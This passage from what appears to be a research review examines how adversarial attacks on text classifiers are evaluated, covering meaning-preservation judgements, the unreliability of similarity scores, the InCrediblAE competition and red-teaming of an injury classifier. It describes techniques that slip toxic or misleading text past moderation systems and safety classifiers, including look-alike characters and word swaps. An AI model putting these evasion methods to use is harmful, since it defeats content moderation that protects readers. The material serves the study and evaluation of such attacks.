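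The larger sample allows a rough estimate of joint success. HateBERT missed 59.0% of the toxic steered statements and 26.9% of the toxic ordinary ones. If those rates hold for statements from toxic prompts, about 39% of the steered statements were both toxic and missed, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones.

The judges also have to know what the intended readers know. The workers rated a post thanking "MGTOW" as non-toxic, probably because they didn't recognise it as the name of a misogynistic group. The group's members would have understood the post differently.

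Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, chose a narrower kind of harm. Their classifier had to block any sentence that continued a story by injuring a character at least as badly as a cut or bruise, on the most natural reading of the text. Illness and death also counted. Contractors wrote stories that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier let through. GPT-3 then paraphrased such stories, with instructions to change the names and details but keep any injury implied by the last sentence. One example in those instructions turns a machete attack on Freddy into the stabbing of Toby, which loses much of the content but keeps the injury.

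Contractors who didn't know where the texts came from then labelled them. All the texts in this table had passed the classifier under attack.

| Source | Texts | Judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten by contractors with a software tool, for training | 4,904 | 62% |
| Rewritten with the tool, for the final test | 1,584 | 84% |

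A count of passed texts would have made the paraphrases look like by far the most productive attack, although about four in five contained no injury. But the 21% doesn't show that GPT-3 was bad at keeping injuries, because the researchers discarded every paraphrase the classifier caught, which removes mostly the injurious ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 paraphrases keep the injury, and the classifier catches 95% of those and passes the 100 harmless ones. Then 45 injurious texts and 100 harmless ones pass, so *r* is only 31%. A better classifier lowers *r* even if the paraphrases are just as faithful.

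For the final test, two contractors checked each rewrite and a third settled disagreements. Ziegler and colleagues also reported that contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes per successful rewrite against the original classifier and 26 minutes against the classifier trained on adversarial texts. This time measures evasion and meaning preservation together, because a rewrite succeeds only if it passes the classifier and still contains an injury.

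The labels were less certain for adversarial texts than for ordinary ones. Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial texts and 0.39% of the ordinary ones, but agreement was easy on the ordinary texts because only 2.4% of them contained an injury.

A yes-or-no label can also stay the same when much of the effect is gone. In the worst of ten examples against the original classifier, a character turns out to have lost a hand. In the worst of ten against the final classifier, a girl who has just died sees her father in the afterlife, which implies only that he had died too. The definition counts both as injuries.

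### How often readers recognise altered toxic text

In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on readers more directly. They placed short toxic sentences inside harmless reviews and changed how the text looked in ways that people would notice but automated moderation tends to overlook.

First, 120 people compared pairs of altered texts and said which made the toxic content easier to recognise. The researchers kept the best 21 of 108 types of alteration. Another 250 people then read 21 texts each on a smartphone, said whether they saw harmful content, and typed out what they had found. Participants reported full recognition 83% of the time. The researchers checked the typed answers against the hidden sentences, because some people had claimed full recognition after finding only a word or two. The corrected average was 80%, ranging from 72%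 to 92% depending on the alteration.

Guessing explains little of this. In two control surveys that contained only harmless text, participants reported harm in about 3% of their judgements. But everyone knew the study was about harmful language, which Yang and colleagues accept may have made people more watchful than they would be on social media.

The alteration that readers recognised most often also usually evaded all ten moderation systems in the main one-attempt test, none of which flagged more than 17% of the altered texts in any category of harm. However, the recognition rates were measured for types of alteration, not for the individual texts that evaded the systems. If the 92% recognition rate holds for the altered texts in this test, then 8% would go unrecognised and at most 17% were flagged, so at least 75% would be both recognisable and unflagged, even for the most resistant system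 and category.

A general similarity score would be a poor substitute for these readers. When Yang and colleagues added more harmless words around the toxic sentence, the embedding of the whole text moved closer to those of harmless reviews. A score based on such embeddings could indicate that the toxic message is mostly gone when readers can still see it.

The opposite mistake matters for training a filter. *TaeBench* (2024), a paper on quality control for toxic adversarial texts, reports errors on toxic and harmless examples separately. After training that balanced the two kinds, one filter still wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless adversarial texts, and another flagged 4%.

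### Changing the label and keeping the rest

A label-changing counterfactual must do the reverse, changing the true label and keeping everything else the same. Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers both instructions. The researchers read every revised film review and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment hadn't changed. For sentence pairs, three other workers checked each new label. But nobody made a comparable check for unnecessary edits.

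"The rest" is hard to define. Two workers revised each film review, and Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap between their edits as the number of positions both had changed divided by the number either had changed. The overlap averaged 25.5%, with 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest ones. Workers with the same instructions mostly changed different parts of the review, so no single revision can serve as the correct answer.

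Some of the edits are tiny. One worker put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "(who are they kidding?)". Another changed a world that "is fantastic" to one that is "supposed to be fantastic". A high similarity score would accurately reflect how much of each review survived, but it wouldn't show that the verdict had changed.

Small edits are not always best for training either. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) separates the features of a text that determine its label from those that merely tend to occur with it. For a text with label *y*, equal to 1 or −1, the edit is

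*z* = [*y z*<sub>r</sub>, *y z*<sub>s</sub>]

where *z*<sub>r</sub> changes the features that determine the label and *z*<sub>s</sub> changes the others. An ideal edit has *z*<sub>s</sub> = 0. But workers who rely on simple patterns may change only some of the features in *z*<sub>r</sub>. If they always replace the adjectives and leave the plot criticism alone, a classifier trained on the pairs can learn that plot criticism doesn't matter.

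*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) gives some support for looser edits. Its machine-written counterfactuals go beyond minimal changes, and classifiers trained on them did better than classifiers trained on Kaushik and colleagues' human revisions in most tests on other kinds of text. The classifiers trained on human revisions did better on tests that people had written in the same way. A counterfactual meant to explain one prediction still needs a small edit, because a large one doesn't show which change mattered.

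### When the true label changes and the prediction doesn't

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the errors that Chen and colleagues later called obstinate. They worked with images, but their main argument is about distances in general. For a correctly classified image *x*, they look for a changed image *x*\* such that

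*f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*), *O*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*), *O*(*x*\*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖*x*\* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The symbol ⊥ stands for an input that people can't label, so turning the image into noise doesn't count. The limit ε rules out picking an unrelated image that the classifier already gets wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to give the official label for 87% of test images, even if the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images within that limit and asked people what digit they now saw. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Automated changes succeeded in 37% of cases and changes made by hand in 88%. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee kept its answer the same even when the correct answer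 had changed.

The guarantee had relied on distance to show that the label was safe. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the true label if every input with the same label as *x* is closer to *x* than every input with a different label:

dist(*x*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) < dist(*x*, *x*<sub>2</sub>) whenever *O*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = *O*(*x*) and *O*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) ≠ *O*(*x*)

They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had one could classify every new input correctly by taking one labelled example from each class and giving the input the label of the nearest example.

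The same argument applies to text. A similarity score that ranked every label-preserving rewrite above every label-changing one would already solve the classification task. A strict threshold can still be useful because it may let through few label-changing rewrites, but it will also reject some good rewrites.

### What each standard requires of a joint measure

The formula *J* = *p* × *r* works for all three standards, but different judges have to supply *r*.

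If the rewrite must keep the original's full content, whether it succeeds depends only on the two texts. A general similarity score could in principle measure this, provided it tracks meaning well enough. Such a score can't suit the other two standards.

If the rewrite must keep its true label, the judges need to know the task. This is easy for film reviews, and the volunteers who checked LBA's rewrites only had to name the sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors had to learn a definition of injury and label ten test stories correctly. Sometimes judges also need facts from outside the text. In fact-checking, a changed year or place can make a claim false, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what happened.

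If the rewrite must keep its effect, the judges should resemble the intended readers, and they will often differ among themselves. Let *E*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if rewrite *i* evades the classifier and 0 otherwise, and let *R*<sub>i</sub> be the share of intended readers on whom it has the effect. Then

*J* = (1/*N*) Σ *E*<sub>i</sub> · *R*<sub>i</sub>

This looks like the BODEGA score, but *R*<sub>i</sub> is a probability, so *J* is the chance that a randomly chosen rewrite gets past the classifier and works on a randomly chosen reader. If the attacker also has to avoid suspicion, *R*<sub>i</sub> should count only readers who get the message and suspect nothing. Measuring *R*<sub>i</sub> takes several readers for each rewrite that evades the classifier, and they should see the rewrite without the original.

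When a counterfactual is meant to change the label, someone who knows the task has to confirm the new label, and someone has to decide which of the other changes to the text that label required. A similarity score can help with that decision only by pointing out large edits.

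## Whether automatic similarity scores track meaning under attack

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so most studies use an automatic score to decide whether a rewrite kept its meaning. Guo and colleagues (2026) still used the cosine similarity between Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings, though they added a label check by GPT-4o. The case for such scores is that they match human ratings on ordinary sentence pairs. For example, *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between its similarity model and human ratings on STS-B, a standard test set.

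Critics reply that an attack searches through many rewrites for one that both changes the prediction and passes the similarity check. A score that is accurate for most rewrites can therefore be wrong for most of the ones the attack returns.

### How selection weakens a good score

Suppose an attack generates 2,000 rewrites, and half of them keep the meaning. A similarity filter passes 90% of the good rewrites and 30% of the bad ones, which leaves 900 good and 300 bad, so 75% of the rewrites that pass are good. Only 5% of these good rewrites fool the classifier, while half of the bad ones change its prediction, often because the true label has changed too. That gives 45 good rewrites and 150 bad ones that evade the classifier, so *r*, the share of evading rewrites that keep their meaning, is only 23%.

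The general rule is easiest to write with odds, meaning the number of rewrites that kept their meaning for each one that didn't. If passing the filter and evading the classifier are independent once we know whether the meaning survived, then

odds(kept | passed, evaded) = odds(kept) × [P(passed | kept) / P(passed | changed)] × [P(evaded | kept) / P(evaded | changed)]

In the example, the odds are 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is the same 23% probability. A test on ordinary pairs measures only the middle factor. The last factor shrinks as the classifier improves, which is why GPT-3's paraphrases of injury stories looked so unfaithful.

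The attack's search makes the problem worse, because it can use any rewrite the score accepts, and wrongly accepted ones are often easier to find. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) gives that name to rewrites that fool the similarity model. In one example, a classifier has to decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side. The rewrite is "Two women are standing down", and the classifier switches to predicting a contradiction. This prediction is correct, but if the similarity model accepts the rewrite, the attack counts it as a classifier error.

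Morris tested how well similarity models filter out changes in meaning by running two attacks at a range of similarity thresholds. The first swapped in WordNet synonyms to fool a classifier, subject to the similarity threshold. The second ignored the classifier and replaced at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score above the threshold. With a good filter, the first attack succeeds often at thresholds where the second rarely does. Morris turned this comparison into a score from 0 to 1 and computed it for nine combinations of classifier and dataset.

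As filters, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. BERTScore scored lower in all nine cases, though once by only 0.001. Yet it had beaten sentence encoders at judging ordinary machine translations and on a set of deliberately tricky paraphrases.

One result gives some support to automatic scores. The first attack succeeded more than twice as often as the second at any given point, and Morris concludes that most adversarial examples may be genuine classifier errors. But this conclusion assumes that the WordNet synonyms in the first attack preserved the meaning.

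### How many of the swaps are synonyms

Chiang and Lee tested this assumption on PWWS, which also takes its substitutes from WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only other word for that sense is "commend". PWWS may instead substitute "urge" or "advocate", which WordNet lists under a second sense, to push for something.

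They examined 4,140 rewrites of news stories that PWWS had produced against BERT, using an automatic tool to identify the sense of each original word. Of the 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped, 20.2% became synonyms in the right sense, 75.4% became synonyms in the wrong sense, and 3.8% became different forms of the same word. The tool can misjudge a sense, and a wrong-sense synonym sometimes happens to fit, so 75.4% is not exactly the share of swaps that damaged the meaning. But the rewrites averaged more than six swaps each, so few can have used only right-sense synonyms.

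Other attacks don't use WordNet. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories and generated 30 candidate replacements for each word with three common methods. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind.

| Source of candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
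| Word vectors, as in TextFooler | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT filling in a blank | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT predicting a word it can see | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

When BERT fills in a blank, it can't see the missing word, so it predicts words that fit the context. It could complete "The film was ___" with "terrible" as easily as with "wonderful". Chiang and Lee did not have people rate the words in the last column. Some of those words may be acceptable in context, but Chiang and Lee describe most of them as unrelated to the original.

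Even if the filter passed every right-sense synonym that BERT suggests for a blank, it would have to reject 99.7% of the other candidates for those synonyms to make up even half of what gets through.

### What the filters miss

Chiang and Lee then tested the filters themselves, starting with word-embedding cosine. They measured how well a threshold separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad substitute, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Cosine scored 0.98 against antonyms because the makers of these vectors had pushed antonyms apart. It also scored 0.90 or above against random words, but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.43 against other forms of the same word.

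A score below 0.5 means other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore favours swaps like "film" to "films". Chiang and Lee noticed that TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, often made ungrammatical swaps of this kind, which its grammar checker, LanguageTool, should have blocked. To see why it hadn't, they took 1,039 correct sentences and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence.

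To test the sentence encoder, they went back to news stories that TextFooler had rewritten and noted which positions it had changed. They then replaced one to ten words at those positions with substitutes of a single kind, such as antonyms or synonyms that matched the word's sense in context. After each change, they computed the cosine similarity between the original and the new text, using the Universal Sentence Encoder and TextFooler's 15-word window.

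Antonyms lowered the similarity score at nearly the same rate as synonyms, although an encoder that tracked meaning should have lowered it much faster for antonyms. Whether the synonyms had the right sense made no difference. Even random common words usually left the cosine above about 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. The scores for the different kinds of substitute overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones. Other encoders gave similar results. Comparing whole texts raised the scores further because more of the words were the same.

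The two filters therefore miss different errors. An attack that uses both filters can at least exclude most antonyms at the word level, but one that takes its candidates from BERT and checks only sentence embeddings has little protection against them.

A newer encoder can fail in the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses SONAR embeddings to compare edits of a long sentence saying that research funding "may be available". The original had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version saying "may very well be available", and 0.98 with a negated version. A filter with a threshold of 0.97 would have rejected the harmless change and accepted the negation, though we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

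Results from Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial searches often find text that passes a similarity threshold but doesn't preserve meaning. When their attacks on question answering used an embedding similarity threshold of 0.75, 93.3% of the apparent successes failed the judge model's final check for equivalence. At 0.80, 85.7% still failed.

### The InCrediblAE competition

The best evidence on joint scores comes from InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition in the CheckThat! evaluation lab. Przybyła and colleagues asked six teams to rewrite 2,231 texts from five tasks. Four were the BODEGA tasks, which cover hyperpartisan news, propaganda, fact-checking and rumours. The fifth was to decide whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19.

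The teams had to fool three classifiers on each task. Two were a small recurrent network and BERT. The organisers kept the third secret until a week before the deadline. It was a RoBERTa model with extra training on rewrites from BERT-ATTACK, which should have made it harder to fool. The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score, the product of evasion, BLEURT similarity and character similarity, over all 15 combinations of task and classifier.

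They also had people check 100 successful rewrites from each team, all from fact-checking against the surprise classifier, because they expected fact-checking to be the hardest task for automatic scores. One participant and one organiser compared each original with its rewrite, with the differences highlighted, and labelled whether the rewrite preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. When the two disagreed, they brought in a third person.

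| Team | Main kind of edit | Average BODEGA score | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Word replacements from several attacks | 0.746 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words replaced or deleted | 0.707 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters and split words | 0.486 | 62% |
| Palöri | Word replacements | 0.478 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Character changes and word replacements | 0.385 | 96% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.351 | 99% |

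The top two teams preserved the meaning in only 18 of their 200 rewrites, while the bottom two preserved it in 195 of theirs. The organisers' baseline, BERT-ATTACK, had an average score of 0.426, higher than that of either of the two teams with the most faithful rewrites.

OpenFact, TextTrojaners and Palöri all used language models to suggest replacement words for this task. Chiang and Lee had found almost no synonyms with the right sense among the words such models suggest. SINAI instead replaced letters with characters that look nearly the same, so a human would still read the same words.

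### Ranking the teams by joint success

The leaderboard includes tasks that nobody checked by hand, so a fair comparison has to use only the automatic scores for attacks on the surprise classifier in the fact-checking task. The judges saw only rewrites that had changed the classifier's prediction, so joint success in the table below is the evasion rate multiplied by the share of checked rewrites that preserved the meaning.

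| Team | Evasion rate | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Meaning preserved | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| OpenFact | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| TurQUaz | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Palöri | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| MMU_NLP | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| SINAI | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

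The ranking by BODEGA score is nearly the reverse of the human ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.94. That figure overstates the problem a little, because the BODEGA score is also meant to reward evasion, and SINAI fooled the classifier only half the time. But the BODEGA score's correlation with joint success, which also counts evasion, is still −0.71.

The semantic component alone has a rank correlation of 0.09 with the human judgements, so it is almost no help in identifying which teams kept the meaning. The correlation is positive only because SINAI ranks first on both measures, and it falls to −0.6 among the other five teams.

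The semantic similarity scores are wrong in scale as well as in order. If they were the probability that a rewrite keeps its meaning, about 84 of TextTrojaners' 100 rewrites would have kept it, but the judges found that seven did. Across all six teams, the scores range from 0.68 to 0.89, while the share of rewrites judged to keep their meaning ranges from 7% to 99%.

MMU_NLP's lead over TurQUaz is too small to matter, because TurQUaz's 62% comes from 100 rewrites and has a standard error of about five percentage points. The order at the top also depends on the classifier. SINAI changed BERT's prediction on 97% of the fact-checking texts, and if readers would accept 99% of those rewrites too, its joint success against BERT on that task would be about 0.96. The surprise classifier's extra training may have helped against look-alike characters, but BERT-ATTACK changes words instead.

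### Why bad rewrites got good scores

Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) read a sample of their own rewrites in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*. Their semantic scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, but only about 15% of the sampled rewrites fully preserved the meaning. About half introduced false information, such as changing "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed the original meaning, and another 10% failed in other ways, for instance by using stray French words.

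One of the reversals changed "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack". This turns a false claim into a true one, so a fact checker is right to change its answer from refuted to supported. The competition still counted the change as a successful attack.

Such rewrites could still get a high semantic score, partly because BODEGA averages BLEURT over all sentences, including the evidence accompanying each claim. Suppose an attack ruins the claim, which scores 0.4, but leaves two evidence sentences unchanged, which score 1 each. The average is (0.4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.8, close to OpenFact's score.

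Lewoniewski and colleagues point out that their texts had about six sentences on average, so most of the content survived even when one sentence was wrong. That is a reasonable defence when preservation is judged over the full content of a long article. In fact-checking, however, the true label depends on a one-sentence claim, so an error in that sentence can change the label.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* describes TextTrojaners' attack, BeamAttack, and its failures. The program either deletes a word or hides it and uses RoBERTa to suggest replacements, then keeps the versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the original label. Once it has enough rewrites that change the prediction (ten in the scenario the judges checked), it submits the one with the highest BLEURT score.

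Of the methods in the competition, this one came closest to selecting rewrites directly by a similarity score. Its rewrites had the second-highest semantic similarity of the six teams but the lowest share of preserved meaning. Judges found that 63% of them changed the meaning and 30% were nonsense. One changed the claim that Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants".

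The BeamAttack paper doesn't report results without the BLEURT step, so choosing by BLEURT may have helped a little. But if all ten candidates are bad, the highest-scoring one is still a bad rewrite. The developers mostly blame the candidates themselves. RoBERTa's suggestions fit the sentence but don't depend on the original word, and deletions often break the grammar.

Across all five tasks, the program repeatedly inserted the same words, including "facts" in 559 cases, "advertisement" in 488 and "nazis" in 137. Such words may well have a strong influence on the classifiers, which would be a real weakness. But the similarity scores suggest a different one, that the classifiers fail on faithful paraphrases.

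The developers suggest checking similarity at every step of the search instead of only at the end. That could help if the similarity score is reliable. But "pants" had already passed the BLEURT check, so using BLEURT at every step would make the search select much harder on an unreliable score.

### How far the result generalises

With only six teams, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.94 about once in 60 times, and one at least as far from zero as −0.71 about once in seven. The first two judges also agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.52. Disagreement of that size could change the order of teams with similar results, but it can't explain the difference between 7% and 96%.

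The human figures may overstate the success of the character-based attacks, because judges assessed only whether the meaning had survived, not how strange the text looked. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that real readers may ignore a message with oddly shaped letters. If an attacker needs readers to trust the text, SINAI's joint success would be lower than 0.50, by an unknown amount.

Defenders of automatic scores can also object that the failure may be much smaller on other tasks, since a changed year can ruin a factual claim but hardly affects whether an article is hyperpartisan. OpenFact's sample is some evidence against this, because one of its examples, "Stay safe when you return to work", seems to come from the COVID-19 tweets. But Lewoniewski and colleagues don't say how many of the rewrites they read came from each task.

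A later comparison covers more tasks. Przybyła and colleagues built an attack called TREPAT, which takes its edits from paraphrases written by a language model. Two linguists compared its rewrites with those of older attacks, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% of cases for propaganda, 66% for fact-checking, 69% for rumours and 75% for hyperpartisan news.

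BLEURT scores sometimes matched the linguists' preferences. For hyperpartisan news with BERT as the target, both versions of TREPAT scored at least 0.90, while the only older attack with any successes scored 0.67. For propaganda, however, TREPAT's better version scored 0.71 and BERT-ATTACK scored 0.72, although the linguists preferred TREPAT. The comparison is rough because the linguists' choices cover four classifiers and these scores cover only one. It suggests that a large difference in BLEURT may be informative even if a small one isn't.

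Outside misinformation, *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that human ratings supported its similarity scores. The study rewrote deceptive statements to fool a detector, and 244 participants rated how realistic each statement was, given a summary of the events behind it. They rated the rewrites as realistic as the originals. But they compared each statement with the summary, not the original statement, so a rewrite could change a detail missing from the summary and still get a good rating.

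Another defence of automatic scores is that researchers have been using the wrong ones. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) presents a score built only to judge whether a simplified legal text keeps its legal meaning. It agreed with human ratings better than any general score in the comparison. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human ratings, but it rated the texts higher than people did in 82% of cases. A score can therefore rank texts roughly correctly and still rate them far too high for use with a threshold. However, JUDGEBERT's advantage was measured on simplifications that nobody had selected for their ability to fool it.

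The same caution applies to chrF. It correlated moderately with human ratings of attacked sentences in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations*, but those attacks had not used chrF as a filter. *From Insight to Exploit* abandons both BERTScore and embedding cosine as measures of adversarial text and uses a language model to rate similarity instead.

Researchers can test newer similarity scores on the competition's rewrites, because CheckThat! Lab has released the judges' labels for 680 pairs, more than the 600 in the competition report. Of these, 318 preserved the meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet.

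In such a test, a score could do very well just by detecting look-alike characters, because nearly all of SINAI's rewrites kept the meaning and nearly all of TextTrojaners' lost it. Comparing good and bad rewrites from the same team would be more informative, and TurQUaz's are the most useful for this because they are the most evenly split. A new score would also have an unfair advantage over BLEURT, since TextTrojaners had already used BLEURT to choose what to submit. To remove that advantage, researchers would have to run the attacks again with the new score as the filter and have people read the results.

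## Human readers and language models as judges of meaning

Human readers usually reject a large share of the rewrites counted as successful attacks. The share depends on the question they are asked and on how often they misjudge unaltered text. Researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge instead because it is faster and cheaper, but its answers need the same checks.

### How readers label attacked reviews

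Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 short reviews of films and businesses. Some were originals, and the rest came from nine word-substitution attacks that had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant first read five original and five altered texts, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same review. They labelled each text positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw other altered reviews beside their originals and rated from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes") whether each kept the original's meaning.

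| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning rating out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
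| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Readers gave 28% of the rewrites a different label from the original's. The same readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points. IGA, a newer version of the genetic attack, added about one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

BAE and CLARE added 33 points. Readers had only two labels to choose from and did little better than guessing on these rewrites. Both attacks take their substitutes from a language model that fills in a blank, so the new word fits the sentence but often changes its meaning. This may be why readers suspected BAE's rewrites less often than most others, even though they mislabelled BAE's the most.

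The Kuleshov attack shows that a rewrite can keep a review's true label while losing much of its content. Readers gave the attack's rewrites the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered reviews, but the rewrites' average meaning rating was only 2.09, where 2 stood for "somehow".

### Success rates after readers have checked the rewrites

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) used readers' ratings to correct an attack's success rate. They ran TextFooler against RoBERTa classifiers and showed five people with native or near-native English up to 100 successful rewrites per setting, each next to its original. The readers rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they agreed that the two texts had similar meanings, and a rewrite counted as preserving meaning if its average rating was at least 2.5. The corrected rate is the reported success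 rate multiplied by the share of rewrites that preserved meaning, which is the *p* × *r* calculation for joint success.

The table compares similarity filters based on two encoders. TextFooler normally uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Herel and colleagues built the other encoder, SPE, by averaging the sentence vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled text.

| | USE: reported | Meaning kept | Corrected | SPE: reported | Meaning kept | Corrected |
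|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 43% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 69% | 61.4% |
| Hate speech | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 70% | 45.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 45% | 30.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 8% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 42% | 36.7% |

In every row, USE has the higher reported rate but SPE has the higher corrected rate. A researcher who looked only at evasion would choose the worse filter each time. SPE does better partly because its classifiers learned to separate texts with opposite labels. SPE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.90 for USE. Some of its classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews, which may help explain the large gain in the last row.

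Length probably explains much of the collapse on Yelp. TextFooler with USE changed about 11% of the words there, or about 14 words in a 130-word review, and any of those replacements can ruin the meaning. The readers' standard was not especially strict, since an average of 2.5 is halfway between "disagree" and "agree", and Morris and colleagues had required an average of "agree".

Readers can also decide which rewrites are good enough for a test set. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark called AdvGLUE from 14 attack methods and five language tasks. A program first dropped any word-level rewrite that didn't fool all three models under attack or that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining rewrite, which was kept only if at least four chose the original label.

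Only about 10% of the rewrites survived. Automatic filters removed 60–80% before anyone read them, often because a rewrite had failed to fool a second model, which has nothing to do with its meaning. Most of the rejected rewrites therefore never reached a reader, although the paper's abstract describes the whole 90% as changing the meaning or misleading readers. Of the rewrites that people read, about 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed, and 20–30% because they agreed on a different label.

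The four-vote rule also removes good text. If five readers each labeled unaltered reviews with 88.8% accuracy, as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and made their mistakes independently, the rule would discard about one unaltered review in ten. AdvGLUE's workers had passed a qualifying test, which should reduce that loss, but real mistakes tend to cluster on ambiguous texts, which could increase it. The loss is acceptable for a benchmark, since a wrong label does more harm than a missing example. However, the share of texts that survive the rule underestimates how often an attack really succeeds.

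### What the question asks

The studies above gave readers different tasks. AdvGLUE's workers only had to label a text. Herel and colleagues asked readers whether two texts had similar meanings and told them to ignore typos and grammar. Morris and colleagues had warned that asking about similarity favours attacks that change few words, so the corrected rates in the table may still be too high.

The wording of a question can also mislead the people who analyse the answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked readers "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" should mean that the reader found no errors. Readers suspected a computer in 44.6% of the texts for which they answered "yes" and 73.0% of those for which they answered "no". Dyrmishi and colleagues report the surprising result that grammar errors don't make readers more suspicious, but if their analysis counted "yes" as an error, the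 finding is the wrong way round.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. CLARE had the highest rate of grammar errors when readers saw its rewrites alone, but the lowest rate of added errors when they also saw the originals. BERT-ATTACK had the lowest rate on the first measure and the highest on the second. Readers also seemed to report fewer errors in texts that had been changed more, while an automatic grammar checker found more. Reversing the answers to the first question removes all of these contradictions, and bad grammar would then make readers more suspicious, as one would expect.

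### Whether readers suspect or notice an edit

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, measured suspicion on a five-point scale because a yes-or-no question doesn't show how sure the reader is. They collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews that were either original or altered by one of four attacks. A rating of 1 meant the reader was very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration, and a 5 meant the reader was very confident that a computer had altered it. The original reviews averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42.

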